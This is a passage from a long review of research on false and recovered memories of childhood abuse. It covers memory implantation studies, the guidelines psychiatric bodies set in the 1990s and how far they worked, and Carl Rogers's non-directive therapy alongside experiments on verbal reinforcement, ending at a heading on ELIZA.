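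Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, reviewed much of the same literature and got different numbers. On average, 47% of participants had some experience of recollection, but only 15% were likely to have a full memory. They count a memory as full only if the person has images and is confident that the images show something real. They warn that researchers can easily mistake belief for memory. In a Dutch study, two-thirds of participants seemed to report memories of footage of the politician Pim Fortuyn's assassination, though no such footage exists. Closer questioning showed that 80% of them believed they had seen the footage but did not remember seeing it.

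This distinction also explains one of the field's most dramatic results. In 2015 Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 21 of the 30 students in one of their experiments (70%) had formed rich false memories of committing a crime. They told the students that they had committed a theft or an assault between the ages of 11 and 14 and had come into contact with the police as a result. Over three weekly interviews, the interviewer claimed to have solid evidence, left long pauses and asked the students to picture the event. Shaw and Porter's definition of a false memory required a student to give at least ten details of their own.

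But someone can supply ten details by guessing. Drouin and colleagues report that when other researchers recoded the transcripts with two schemes that separated memories from beliefs, the rate fell to 30% under one and 26% under the other. Another 43% accepted the crime, or could picture it, without seeming to remember it. The lower figures are still alarming, because the students had committed no such crime. They are also close to the rates for getting lost in a shop, though the crime was a far more serious event.

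### What makes false memories more or less likely

Implantation studies differ a good deal in how hard the interviewer pushes. Pérez-Mata and Diges (2024), in *False memories in forensic psychology*, estimate that about 15% of adults come to remember a plausible false event in detail after repeated questioning, and more than 35% do when the interviewer also asks them to picture it. Doctored photographs can also lead people to form false memories. Wade and colleagues showed 20 students a fake picture of themselves as children in a hot air balloon. By the third interview, half had a clear or partial memory of the ride, and some described feelings and surroundings that were not in the picture.

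*Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest comparison of weaker and stronger suggestion. The researchers interviewed 52 people three times about plausible childhood events that the participants' parents had confirmed never happened. In the "minimal suggestion" condition, the interviewer was friendly and said the stories came from the participant's parents. In the "massive suggestion" condition, the interviewer also guided participants to imagine the event, praised any details they produced and urged them to try harder.

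False memories in the minimal condition rose from about 15% at the first interview to 27% at the third. With massive suggestion, they rose from about 25% to 56%. Pressure and praise roughly doubled the final rate, but the minimal condition is perhaps more useful for judging ordinary conversations, because its interviewers used none of the special techniques and the rate still nearly doubled.

Oeberst and colleagues then tried to undo the false memories without telling participants which events were false. The interviewers reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story, and explained that repeated questioning can lead people to remember things that never happened. False memory rates fell to about their level at the first interview. True memories were less affected, which matters because a technique that made people doubt all their memories would be useless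 to someone who had really been abused.

False beliefs were harder to reverse than false memories. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) notes that after the reversal, about 60% of people in the massive condition still accepted the false event. A year later, long after everyone had learned the truth, only 5% of people still had false memories, but about a quarter either remembered or accepted the event.

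Greene and colleagues tested a simpler remedy on the 123 participants in the Irish replication by telling them plainly that the researchers had made the story up. The share who believed it fell at once from 52% to 7%. The share who remembered it fell more slowly, from 14% before the explanation to 11% just after it and 6% three days later. Nine of the 13 people who still remembered the event just after the explanation no longer believed it had happened, so they had nonbelieved memories, as some retractors do.

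Richer memories were harder to give up. One participant who still believed the story after the explanation thought this was probably because they had spent so much time talking about it that it had started to feel like a memory. Others may never have been fully convinced. In the follow-up survey, 17% said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer.

### From the shopping centre to the consulting room

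Wade and colleagues think laboratory rates may understate how often false memories form in real cases, which can involve stronger influences. Szojka and colleagues think these rates make false accusations look more common than they are. They point out that the experimenter supplies a complete story, surrounds it with true stories and attributes it to a relative who was there. A therapist who suspects abuse usually has no such story and no witness, so the patient has to supply the scene.

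In false feedback experiments, researchers tell people, mostly in general terms, that they probably had some childhood experience. Brewin and Andrews found that this raises belief in the event slightly, and that participants on average still think it unlikely. A single remark that someone's symptoms look like those of abuse may therefore have little effect on most people.

The seriousness of the event also matters. Children in one experiment were much less likely to accept a false story about a rectal enema than one about getting lost, and Szojka and colleagues argue that abuse is similarly hard to imagine for a child who has not experienced it. They also mention the shame and fear that keep real victims quiet, and the many checks an accusation must pass before it reaches court. These are good reasons not to apply the 35% to children who report abuse, but they are less reassuring about adults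 in suggestive therapy. Those adults know what abuse is, and a therapist may tell them that people like them have usually suffered it, and two of Nelson and Simpson's retractors did come to remember enemas.

Adults in experiments have also accepted false suggestions about events much worse than getting lost. Porter and colleagues told 77 students that they had experienced a serious animal attack, accident or similar event that had not happened to them. The interviewers pressed those who couldn't remember, taught them guided imagery and asked them to think about the event every night. After three interviews, 26% had a complete false memory and 30% a partial one, although the false memories were less vivid than real ones. These methods resemble those that retractors describe.

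The largest difference between the experiments and the therapy is the amount of suggestion. Participants in the Irish study filled in a booklet and had two interviews of 20 to 30 minutes, while the therapy that retractors describe often went on for months or years. Rates of false memory usually rise from one interview to the next, so months of suggestion might mislead people who would resist an experimenter. But most people who are going to accept a suggestion may do so early. Nobody can ethically run the experiment that would decide this. Researchers have since used a chatbot to ask misleading questions, but replacing the interviewer doesn't remove the ethical problem.

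Patients also have more reason to look for a memory than someone asked about a shopping trip, because they hope to get better. Oeberst told Inverse that people who search for a memory "usually find something". But accepting that a parent abused you can mean losing your family, which ought to make many patients more careful than a participant with nothing at stake.

For these reasons, the experiments are better evidence of which methods are risky than of how many patients those methods mislead. Even with a reliable figure for that, a court or a family could not tell from it how likely a particular memory is to be false. Suppose a therapist suggests forgotten abuse to 100 patients, and one in ten of those who were never abused forms a false memory. If none of the 100 was abused, the therapist will hear ten memories, all false. If 50 were abused and 20 of them remember it during the therapy,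 the therapist will hear 25 memories, five of them false. The suggestion misleads the same share of never-abused patients in both cases, but the proportion of memories that are false falls from 100% to 20%.

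## The rules psychiatrists and psychologists adopted, and how far they worked

Professional bodies had to decide what their members could do while researchers were still arguing about how many people suggestion can mislead. The American Psychiatric Association issued a statement in 1993 and another in 2000, which it reaffirmed in 2013. The Canadian Psychological Association published guidelines in 1996 and updated them in 2001. In Britain, the Royal College of Psychiatrists published three pages of recommendations in 1997, titled *Reported recovered memories of child sexual abuse*.

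The psychiatrists' rules cover a fairly narrow group of patients. The College was mainly concerned with adults who report having had no memory at all of abuse that lasted years. The American Psychiatric Association's *Therapies Focused on Memories of Childhood Physical and Sexual Abuse* (2000) excludes people who enter therapy already remembering abuse and people with memories that reliable outside sources have confirmed. Neither document covers, for example, a woman who has always remembered that her stepfather abused her.

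### Looking for abuse the patient does not remember

The College ruled out diagnosing past abuse from a checklist of symptoms. A child's symptoms may lead a clinician to suspect and investigate current abuse, but symptoms cannot establish that an adult who remembers no abuse was abused. The American psychiatrists agreed that no set of symptoms is specific to abuse, but stressed that abused children are more likely to have serious psychiatric problems later.

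Even if a symptom is more common among adults who were abused as children, most people who have it may never have been abused, so the higher rate doesn't justify using a checklist of symptoms to identify past abuse. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 adults were abused as children, and that a symptom affects 30% of them and 15% of everyone else. The symptom is twice as common among those who were abused, but 120 of the 180 people who have it never were.

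The College also advised psychiatrists to avoid memory recovery techniques, including interviews under drugs, hypnosis, regression therapy (in which the patient tries to return to an earlier age), guided imagery, "body memories", literal interpretation of dreams, and journaling. The College knew of no evidence that drugs or hypnosis can reveal accurate information about a person's past.

The rule can cover journaling, even though a diary needs no trance and the patient writes it without the therapist present. It applies to techniques "based upon the expectation of past sexual abuse" that the patient does not remember. Journaling therefore counts as a memory recovery technique if a therapist has told the patient that writing will bring out what her father did, but not if she keeps a diary to find out what sets off her panic attacks.

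This rule can protect people who did suffer abuse as well as people who did not. A deliberate search may create false memories. Mollon (1998), in *False memories*, warns patients that it may also turn up real events they have avoided thinking about, and that these may overwhelm them.

### Cues the therapist does not intend

Psychiatrists may not use forceful or persuasive interviewing. The College added that patients are susceptible to "subtle suggestions and reinforcements", whether or not the doctor intends them. The therapist who stayed silent until his patient mentioned sexual abuse could have broken this rule without asking any leading questions.

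In *Recovered memory*, Sydney Brandon, the psychiatrist who chaired the College's working group, showed how far such influence could go by quoting a patient who used to walk around saying that her family had abused her, and who "had to say it a lot to really believe it". Brandon was more worried about therapists who had not started out believing that adults with relationship problems must have been abused as children, but whose colleagues had persuaded them of it.

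Therapists can decide to stop using hypnosis, but it is much harder to stop giving cues they don't notice. The College therefore recommended training and supervision. It said trainees should learn how memory works and how strongly a therapist's opinions and prejudices can affect a patient. Anyone working with cases of sexual abuse or recovered memory, including senior psychiatrists, should have access to expert advice and regular peer supervision. A colleague may notice that a therapist always returns to the same relative, even if the therapist and the patient do not. The College also said psychiatrists should know what techniques the rest of their team were using.

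The College applied similar reasoning to multiple personality disorder, now called dissociative identity disorder, which some therapists linked to forgotten abuse. It had little doubt that therapists had produced some of the cases. It advised psychiatrists to be sympathetic to a patient with apparently separate personalities, but not to give the personalities undue attention or encourage the patient to develop more.

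### Neutrality and doubt

The American psychiatrists built their rules around neutrality. They said psychiatrists should be empathic and non-judgmental, and should not prejudge whether a report is true or what caused the patient's difficulties. A therapist who is certain that childhood has nothing to do with a patient's depression breaks this rule as much as one who is certain that childhood played a part.

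When no outside evidence is available, therapy may help patients reach their own conclusions about a new memory or adapt to not knowing what happened. Carl Rogers's non-directive therapy had left conclusions to the client decades earlier, but here the reason was partly that the therapist doesn't know what happened either. The American psychiatrists thought treatment could still reduce the effect of the memories on the patient's present life. They also told psychiatrists who appear as expert witnesses not to say publicly, based on what they saw in therapy, whether an uncorroborated new memory is accurate.

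Under the College's rules, a psychiatrist should stay neutral but "should normally explore his or her doubts with the patient" about memories of abuse that the patient had completely forgotten. This is especially important if the patient intends to act on the memory outside therapy.

The American statement of 1993 puts more weight on the harm doubt can do. A 1994 summary reprinted by ICSA, an organisation that studies cults, quotes its warning that expressing disbelief is likely to cause patients further pain and make them less willing to seek treatment. But the statement also tells clinicians not to press patients to believe in events that may not have occurred. The two bodies' advice is compatible if the therapist questions the memory and not the patient's honesty. A therapist could say, "I believe that you remember this, and I don't know whether it happened," though that is hard to say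 to someone in distress.

Mollon's information sheet for patients makes the subject easier to raise because it explains memory in general before anyone has to discuss a particular accusation. It says that memory is partly accurate and prone to many errors, that nobody accurately recalls anything from before their first birthday, and that a false memory can feel as vivid as a true one. It also warns that acting against someone solely because of a memory recovered in therapy would be "most unwise".

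The College was not entirely consistent about when doubt is necessary. It accepted that a psychiatrist could legitimately leave a recovered memory unquestioned while it "remains within the privacy of the consulting room", although this risked helping to create a life history based on a false belief. The literary scholar Elaine Showalter disliked this concession. In *Sex, lies and therapy* (1998), she argues that when doctors collude with a patient's false beliefs, they encourage the public to believe in such things too.

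The stronger objection is that a belief nobody questions in therapy can take over the patient's life before the patient accuses anyone, as the retractors' accounts show. Raising a doubt for the first time is also much harder after a year of apparent agreement.

### Before a confrontation

Some of the retractors' therapists had told them to break off contact with their families. The College said that psychiatrists should rarely discourage or forbid such contact, and should not require a patient to confront an alleged abuser. They should instead help the patient think through the possible consequences beforehand, and at this point it is appropriate to encourage a search for corroboration. The same applies to a lawsuit, which psychiatrists should neither encourage nor discourage.

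Once the accusation is known outside the consulting room, the psychiatrist has duties to other people too. There is rarely a good reason for the whole team to refuse to meet the family. If there are reasonable grounds to believe the accusation, and other children may be at risk, the psychiatrist must inform social services. If someone else reports the case on grounds the psychiatrist thinks are inadequate, the psychiatrist should be prepared to say so clearly.

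The College opposed a legal duty to report every allegation an adult makes about childhood abuse. The press misreported this as a much worse rule. In *Recovering Memory Banned by Psychiatrists*, a reprint of a 1997 *Daily Telegraph* article, Hall (1998) wrote that the College had told psychiatrists to resist adult patients' attempts to report abuse to the authorities.

One of Mollon's patients shows why it helps to look for evidence before a confrontation. For years she had images of herself as a child with a man on top of her. She hated her father and concluded that he was the man. When she accused him, he denied it, and the family split. Some years later her sister told her that their grandfather, by then dead, had abused them both, and that she had seen it happen.

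The patient never remembered the abuse itself, and the sister's account is the only evidence. If the sister is right, a therapist who endorsed the accusation would have supported a false charge against the father, and one who treated the images as false memories would have dismissed real abuse. No therapist contributed to the mistake, since all of this happened before the patient sought help.

*Recovered Memories* (Pettifor, Crozier and Chew, 2001) uses three fictional cases involving sexual abuse to show psychologists how to apply the Canadian guidelines, perhaps because real patients rarely fit a rule neatly.

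### The quarrel among the professionals

The College's sections could not agree on the full report from which the rules came, so in October 1997 the College published only the rules, as official policy. The report, *Recovered memories of childhood sexual abuse*, came out the following April under the names of Brandon, Boakes and colleagues instead of the College's. It went further than the rules, describing memories that return after long amnesia as likely to be false, particularly if someone had used extraordinary means to recover them.

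Cooper (1998) reports in *Recovered memory dismissed by doctors* that one member of the working group refused to sign. Another source told Cooper that the original draft was so inflammatory that it read like a newsletter of the British False Memory Society, which represents accused families. In *Memories of abuse*, a letter to The Independent, a clinician called earlier talk of a split between sceptics and believers "something of an exaggeration", because many psychiatrists believed some patients and doubted others.

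Mollon wrote the best-known defence of the clinicians. He accepted that therapists should not search for memories, and that nobody can reliably tell a true childhood memory from a false one without further evidence. But he complained that the campaign against false memories was discrediting real ones. He argued that "recovered memory therapy" was a label invented by allies of the false memory societies, and that no recognised school of therapy used it. He also cited a newspaper report of a woman who killed herself after a psychiatrist told her that her memories of abuse by her father were false, although her mother had confirmed them.

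Brandon (1998), in *Commentary*, replied that many American therapists had used the label for themselves, and that newspaper stories are not clinical evidence. The second point is fair, although Mollon needed only one such case to show that disbelief can do harm. In Mollon's experience, patients usually remembered the abuse first and sought therapy because of it, often when they had a child or when a child reached the age at which the abuse had happened. Brandon's experience was different, but he conceded that nobody really knew what was happening in Britain.

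Better evidence came a year later in *Characteristics, context and consequences of memory recovery among adults in therapy* (Andrews, Brewin and colleagues, 1999), which reported interviews with 108 British psychologists who had treated clients with recovered memories. The therapists could describe how the first memory came back for 634 clients, 32% of whom had recovered it before entering any kind of therapy. The interviews covered 236 clients in detail. Therapists had used techniques to help 42% of these clients remember, but they had done so before the first memory appeared with only 22% of the 236.

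These figures partly support both sides. Most of the memories did not begin with a memory recovery technique. But among clients who recovered their first memory with the therapist being interviewed, just under a third had undergone at least one technique beforehand. The therapists were members of the British Psychological Society, not fringe practitioners. They also used techniques to fill out memories that had already begun to return, which can add false details to a real fragment.

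The therapists reported corroboration in 41% of the detailed cases, and the rate was about the same whether or not they had used techniques first. This supports the clinicians, but only weakly, because the therapists had seen or heard the evidence themselves in only 11% of the corroborated cases and relied on what clients told them in the rest. Mollon also co-wrote the study with others who had joined in the dispute.

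The American Psychological Association, which is separate from the psychiatrists' association, appointed a working group of three clinicians and three memory researchers. The clinicians and the researchers both accepted that a recovered memory can be true or false, but they agreed on little else. Much of their 1998 report consists of each side criticising the other.

Davies, Morton and colleagues (1998), in *Recovered Memories in Theory and Practice*, complain that clinicians could not learn from this report how to avoid leading patients into false memories. They blame the lack of a shared account of how memory works. The British Psychological Society's working party also included both researchers and clinicians. After ten months of regular meetings, it agreed on a short report with practical guidelines, published in 1995.

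Three of the four British critics had sat on that working party, so they were comparing the American group's work with their own. They acknowledged that the American group had not been explicitly asked to write guidelines, and that their own guidelines were not based on a systematic grading of the evidence. Still, the complaint seems right. Therapists seeing patients need to know what not to ask, and the two camps could have agreed on that without settling whether repression exists.

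### Lawsuits and insurers

The College had some means of enforcing its rules. Hall reported that it could remove senior psychiatrists from their training role, expel members and report them to the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors. In the United States, much of the pressure came from courts and insurers.

In *Ramona v. Isabella*, Gary Ramona, a wine executive, sued his daughter's counsellor, her psychiatrist and the hospital after he lost his marriage and his job. His daughter Holly, a Californian student, had gone to a family counsellor, Marche Isabella, for bulimia, and in treatment she came to remember her father raping her. The psychiatrist interviewed her under sodium amytal, and she confronted her father at the hospital with Isabella present.

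In 1994 a jury found that Holly Ramona's therapists had been negligent and awarded her father about $500,000, which Cooper gives as £335,000. The jury judged the treatment and did not decide whether the abuse had happened, and Holly never withdrew her accusation. The case alarmed therapists because malpractice claims normally come from patients. It showed that a patient's father might sue even if the patient was satisfied with the treatment.

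Courts elsewhere did not necessarily agree. Showalter mentions the first British case of this kind, in which a father and daughter sued a Scottish health trust after the daughter withdrew accusations of rape and murder. A judge later dismissed the father's claim, ruling that the psychiatrists owed him no duty of care.

In *Burgus v. Braun*, a patient sued over beliefs she had formed in treatment and later rejected. Patricia Burgus had sought help for depression after the birth of her second son. During years of treatment under Bennett Braun, a prominent Chicago psychiatrist, she came to believe that she had many personalities and had taken part in a satanic cult that killed and ate people. Her two young sons also spent almost three years in hospital. The defendants settled in 1997 for $10.6 million, according to press reports at the time, though Showalter gives $13.5 million and calls it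 an award of damages. In 1999 Illinois suspended Braun's licence for two years.

By May 1998, American colleagues were telling Brandon that new cases had fallen sharply, and one said that "the epidemic is over". This was an impression from conversations rather than a count of cases. Brandon attributed the fall to successful lawsuits, insurance companies' refusal to pay for recovered memory therapy, restrictions by hospitals, and education of professionals and the public.

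Insurers' refusals to pay may have mattered more than they seem to. Lynn Price Gondolf and JK both stopped therapy because the money ran out, and they began to give up their beliefs only after they had left. An insurer can force the same break from therapy without persuading the therapist or the patient of anything. This is a crude remedy, because it also ends treatment for patients whose memories are true.

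### Did therapists change?

If the rules worked, fewer therapists should now be suggesting forgotten abuse to patients, and fewer patients should be recovering memories of it in therapy. The American national survey gives some support to this. In *Reports of Recovered Memories of Abuse in Therapy*, Patihis and Pendergrast report that 9% of participants said a therapist had discussed the possibility of repressed abuse with them, and 5% had come to remember, during therapy, abuse they had not known about before. Such reports were most common among people who had started therapy in the 1990s.

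Brewin describes a French survey, modelled on this one, that found lower rates and a similar trend. In the French survey, 4.4% of the public had seen a therapist who discussed repressed abuse, and 2.5% had recovered memories of abuse in therapy. These discussions were most common between 1995 and 1999 and least common between 2015 and 2018.

It is hard to know how much of this decline to credit to the rules, because the statements, lawsuits, insurers' refusals and bad publicity all came within a few years of each other. The American statement of 2000 was probably not the main cause, since Brandon's colleagues thought the wave had passed by 1998. Part of the decline in the American survey may not be real, because people who began therapy recently have had less time to recover memories.

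The surveys are also an imperfect measure of what the rules forbid. Brewin points out that the American respondents were not asked whether they or their therapist had raised the subject first, or whether the memory had returned before that. If a patient asks about repression and the therapist explains why it is disputed, that counts as a discussion too. Of those who recovered memories, only 42% mentioned sexual abuse, while 74% mentioned emotional abuse and 51% physical abuse. A commentary on the survey, *False Memories and True Memories of Childhood Trauma*, questions how far one can generalise from participants recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

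Even so, the practice has not disappeared. For *Reports of recovered memories in therapy in undergraduate students*, Patihis, Wood and colleagues surveyed students in the American South, most of whom would have been too young for therapy in the 1990s. Of the 188 who had been in therapy or counselling, 8% reported that during it they had come to remember abuse they had not known about. That is only about 15 people, but 60% of them had cut off contact with someone as a result. The survey could not establish whose memories were true, so some of them may have been right to do so.

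Therapists' beliefs have moved in the opposite direction from the rules, if they have moved at all. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* (Radcliffe and Patihis, 2025) cites a review of 21 surveys from several countries. In the 1990s, 61% of 719 clinical psychologists believed in repressed memory, compared with 76% of 1,586 in surveys since 2010. Radcliffe and Patihis also surveyed 178 British mental health professionals, and more than 78% believed in repression to some degree.

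Brewin doubts that these numbers show belief in unconscious repression. A typical survey asks whether people can repress traumatic experiences for many years and then recover them. In one study, researchers added a version in which people "deliberately" blocked the experience out, and respondents agreed with it just as often. Many respondents may mean only that people can push something out of their minds and remember it later. The surveys also used different samples, so the rise of 15 percentage points may not be a real change in opinion.

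The rules govern what therapists do, not what they believe. A psychologist can believe in repression and still refuse to look for repressed memories, and Brewin cites evidence that therapists report being more cautious about this than they were twenty years earlier. Surveys of practice are therefore more informative than surveys of belief, and some of them are worrying. In an Italian study of cognitive behavioural therapists and trainees, half of those who answered the question sometimes told patients that they might have traumatic memories they were unaware of. Those who did this more often also tended to report more patients who recovered such memories. The correlation was moderate (0.39), and the causation could run either way, since a therapist who has seen patients recover memories may be more inclined to mention the possibility.

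Some German psychotherapists were still using methods that the College had warned against. Among those who answered a question about techniques for recovering memories, 38% had used dream interpretation, and 48% had used an "affect bridge", a hypnotherapy method in which the patient follows a present feeling back to an earlier time they felt it. The College's rules never bound German therapists, but this suggests that the warnings of the 1990s had not been accepted throughout the profession.

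A list of techniques also goes out of date. The College's list does not mention eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), in which a patient thinks about a traumatic memory while making guided eye movements. Health authorities widely recommend EMDR for post-traumatic stress, and its purpose is to make the patient's existing memories less distressing. But 79% of the Italian therapists thought it useful for recovering memories. In the American survey, 13% of the people who had EMDR reported recovering memories of abuse that were new to them, although this was just 23 people. The College's condition about expecting abuse that the patient does not remember would cover EMDR when it is used to recover memories, but a therapist who reads only the list would not know that.

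### Outside the consulting room

Professional rules bind only the members of a profession. Brandon acknowledged that most of the American therapists involved were not psychiatrists or even mental health professionals. In Britain, John Morton, a psychologist on the British Psychological Society's working party, said that the society could discipline a chartered psychologist, through a committee with a non-psychologist majority, whereas "therapist" was a generic term.

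Most recovered memories may not involve a therapist of any kind. In another French survey, 90% of the memories that people had previously been unaware of came back outside therapy. Even if therapists followed the rules perfectly, then, most memory recovery would be unaffected. The figure does not show that an hour with a friend is riskier than an hour with a therapist, because people spend far more of their lives outside therapy than in it.

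Much of the remembering that happens outside therapy may need no rules. Mollon cites a nine-year study of 46 women who reported childhood sexual abuse, 25 of whom had forgotten it for 15 to 54 years. Of those who had forgotten, 73% recovered their first memories before entering therapy, mostly between 1979 and 1985, when survivor groups and popular books on the subject were still rare. None named a book as the trigger, and 65% obtained some outside confirmation. A memory that returns because a friend describes a similar experience may well be true, and there is little reason to want a rule against such conversations.

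Therapy looks much more important when we start from the accusations. Otgaar and colleagues report that in the survey of accused American families, 86% of the accusers were in therapy at the time. This figure is probably too high for accusations in general, because families who blame a therapist may be more likely to join the societies through which researchers find them. But both findings could be right, since a memory may begin at home and become an accusation only after months of discussing it with a therapist.

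In the British interviews, however, 118 cases involved a memory of abuse or maltreatment by a known person who was still alive, and the client confronted that person or broke off contact in only 37% of them. Clients who did so were more likely to have found corroboration (58%, against 33% of the others). Either the evidence gave them the confidence to act, or the confrontation led someone else to confirm what had happened.

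American states have since extended the time limits for claims of childhood abuse, to age 40 in California, 48 in Connecticut and 55 in New York (Anderson, 2025). Some laws also suspend the limits temporarily so that people can bring claims about abuse from decades ago. These changes help people who always remembered their abuse but needed years before they could talk about it. They have also brought recovered memories back into American courtrooms, potentially including some that formed without any therapist a professional body could discipline.

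## Carl Rogers's recorded sessions and the ELIZA program: can a listener avoid steering?

In their rules of the 1990s, psychiatrists told doctors not to suggest past events to their patients. The American psychologist Carl Rogers had gone further in the 1940s, asking therapists to suggest nothing at all. He set out this non-directive therapy long before the recovered memory affair began, although it can look like an answer to it.

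The ideal of neutrality predates Rogers. In 1912 Freud advised analysts to be like a mirror and show patients only what the patients had shown them, although he interpreted a great deal himself. In the 1990s, professional bodies applied a similar ideal mainly to claims about the past, and still allowed psychiatrists to ask questions and give advice. The Royal College of Psychiatrists even wanted psychiatrists to raise doubts about some memories, which Rogers's method rules out.

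### What a non-directive therapist does

In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) told counsellors to refrain from questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and reassurance. This leaves them mostly with reflection, which means restating the attitude or feeling the client has just expressed. They accept what the client says without approving or disapproving of it. Clients choose the topics, how often to meet and when to stop.

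Suppose a client says that her stomach hurts whenever she drives to her parents' house. The therapist answers, "Just going there makes you feel ill." She says it feels more like waiting to be told off than like illness. "You expect them to criticise you," the therapist says. She laughs, says this is ridiculous at forty and starts talking about her job. The therapist lets her change the subject and doesn't bring up her parents again. Near the end of the hour she asks whether something could have happened in that house. "You're wondering if there is more behind it," the therapist replies, and waits.

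The therapist's first reflection was slightly wrong, and the client corrected it. Inviting such corrections is one purpose of reflecting. The therapist never told her what a stomach ache might mean, but still had to choose what to reflect, and could have reflected her laugh or the word "ridiculous" instead.

Rogers accepted that people repress things, but he expected clients to uncover "all the repressed elements which it is necessary to uncover" at their own pace, and to stop if a subject became too painful. A therapist who believes this has no reason to look for a hidden trauma. But the method offers little protection to a client who arrives with a false belief about the past. Rogers wanted therapists to understand clients as they seem to themselves, and a therapist who does only that will never ask whether the belief is true.

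The method is also harder than it looks. Rogers quotes a young minister learning it who struggled when clients did not know what to do next and asked for a hint. The minister was tempted to interpret, and wondered if it was right to leave someone helpless when a counsellor might show them the way out.

Rogers could see such difficulties in his own work because he recorded it. Bozarth (2026) credits him and his colleagues as the first to study audio recordings of therapy to find out what took place. By 1946 Rogers was finding "vestiges of subtle directiveness" in cases that he and a colleague had published a few years before. He thought they had gradually got rid of these vestiges.

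### Murmurs and plural nouns

Joel Greenspoon, a graduate student at Indiana University, suspected that non-directive therapists still steered their clients. He argued that a therapist's "um-hmm" reinforces what the client is doing, so the client does it more often (Behavior Analysis History, *Greenspoon, Joel*).

Greenspoon published his test in 1955. He asked 75 students to say words that came to mind, without forming sentences, in a 50-minute session. The experimenter murmured "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun with one group and "huh-uh" with another. Two more groups each heard one of these sounds after every word that was not a plural noun, and a control group heard neither. EBSCO's *Verbal Conditioning* reports that students who heard "mmm-hmm" after plural nouns said more than twice as many of them, while "huh-uh" made plural nouns rarer. But both sounds increased the number of other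 words, so "huh-uh" did not simply work as a punishment.

Ten students noticed the connection between their words and the sounds, and Greenspoon left them out of the analysis, according to Maxwell's *The Effects of Degree of Structure of Paradigm and Reinforcement on Awareness* (1970). The other students apparently changed what they said without realising it.

Later researchers doubted this last point more than the effect itself. *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* reports a follow-up at Harvard in which 13 of 14 participants said more plural nouns when the experimenter murmured approval or wrote the words down. The median increase was 95%. But 12 of the 14 had noticed what the experimenter was doing, and one remarked that "for a while you liked nouns".

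Greenspoon had also asked only four questions to find out who was aware. *The Role of Awareness in Verbal Learning* (Bulgarella, 1965) describes a similar experiment by Saul Levin. A short interview identified three of 60 participants as aware, and a longer one identified 16 more. The others, as a group, showed no learning. Charles Spielberger and Douglas DeNike then repeated Greenspoon's study with a longer interview and better-matched groups, and found no effect among unaware participants.

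Don Dulany proposed an explanation for Greenspoon's result. A participant might wrongly guess that the experimenter wanted words from a single category, and so say "diamonds, rubies, pearls". That guess would still produce plural nouns, but the participant would not mention plurals in an interview. *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning* (Dixon, 1966) reports that in Dulany's own version of the experiment, people who had made this guess changed the most, and people with no theory did no better than the control group.

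In another study, by George Mandler and Kaplan, "mmm-hmm" seemed to have almost no effect overall. But when the researchers asked participants what they had taken it to mean, they found that those who heard it as approval had said more plural nouns, and those who heard it as criticism had said fewer. The sound probably worked less as an automatic reward than as a clue to what the listener wanted. That is a concern for therapy, because a patient who hopes to get better has far more reason to look for such clues than a student reciting words.

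Reciting words is also very unlike talking about one's life. In *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, William Verplanck, a psychologist at Harvard, tried to show the same effect in ordinary conversation. He had 17 students hold conversations of at least half an hour with a total of 24 people, including friends and roommates, who did not know they were in an experiment. In most of these conversations, the student spent the first ten minutes only counting opinions, defined as statements that began with phrases such as "I think". For the next ten minutes the student agreed with or paraphrased each opinion, and for the last ten the student disagreed or said nothing.

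When the student agreed or paraphrased, opinions rose from a median of 32% of statements to 56%, and the share went up in all 24 people. The median then fell back to 33%. Paraphrasing is close to what Rogers's therapists do, and Verplanck stressed that the students added nothing new to the conversation.

But these figures deserve little trust. The students knew what result to expect, and nearly all of them counted by making marks on paper while they talked. Verplanck rejected "without hesitation" the possibility that they had made up the data. When Nathan Azrin and colleagues had students repeat the exercise in 1961, they found that some students had departed from the procedure or made up results.

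### Forty excerpts from one therapy

In 1966 Charles Truax, a psychologist who had worked with Rogers, looked for reinforcement in recordings of Rogers's therapy sessions. Rogers held that a therapist's acceptance should be unconditional. If he achieved this, his warmth should not have depended on what the client said.

Truax took 40 short excerpts from one long, successful therapy. Each contained a statement by the client and what Rogers said before and after it. Raters scored the client's statements on nine qualities, including how much insight they showed and how closely the client's way of speaking resembled Rogers's. The raters also scored Rogers's responses for empathy, warmth and directiveness.

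Rogers responded selectively to five of the nine qualities in the client's statements. For example, he tended to be warmer or more empathic when the client showed insight or spoke more like he did. Over the course of the therapy, four of these five qualities changed in the direction his responses favoured, while only one of the other four changed.

The study can't establish that Rogers trained his client, because it covered one client and nobody varied Rogers's warmth to see what would happen. Insight is supposed to grow in a successful therapy, and Rogers had described that pattern in 1946 without appealing to reinforcement. Perhaps he was warmer when the client was making progress, and the client would have improved anyway. The client's growing resemblance to Rogers is harder to explain as recovery, though people who talk together for a long time often start to sound alike.

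Truax had better evidence that Rogers's warmth varied than that this variation changed the client, because the first claim doesn't depend on what caused the change. Rogers had more practice than almost anyone at accepting everything equally, and he still seems to have had preferences that a client could notice.

### Introducing content and reinforcing it

A listener introduces content by mentioning an event, person, cause or interpretation that the speaker has not mentioned. A listener reinforces content by responding to something the speaker has said in a way that makes more of it likely. Therapists can learn to avoid introducing content, and anyone with a transcript can check whether they succeeded by comparing each reply with what the client had already said. Reinforcement is much harder to detect because a single warm reply looks harmless. Truax had to compare dozens of excerpts to find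 a pattern.

A listener who stays silent still influences the speaker. Some of Verplanck's subjects became angry or left when the student went quiet. A realistic standard for a therapist or a chatbot is therefore to avoid introducing content, rather than to avoid all influence. The College had already warned psychiatrists about unintended reinforcement.

A listener can reinforce only what the speaker actually says. The Harvard experimenters also tried to reinforce adverbs, but nine of 16 participants never said one, so there was nothing to reward. Similarly, a therapist who never mentions abuse cannot reinforce talk of abuse in a client who never brings it up.

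This protection is weaker than it sounds, because people can move from a vague remark to a serious one in small steps. Suppose the woman with the stomach ache says that something always felt wrong in her parents' house, and the therapist leans forward. She may then search for an example. If the therapist shows more interest in her father than in the damp and the arguments about money, she may search for examples about him. The conversation is now about what her father did, although the therapist has introduced nothing.

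These experiments measured only what people said, and someone can talk more about her father without forming a new memory of him. Praise was only one part of the heavier suggestion that Oeberst and colleagues used, so its separate effect on memory is unknown.

### ELIZA

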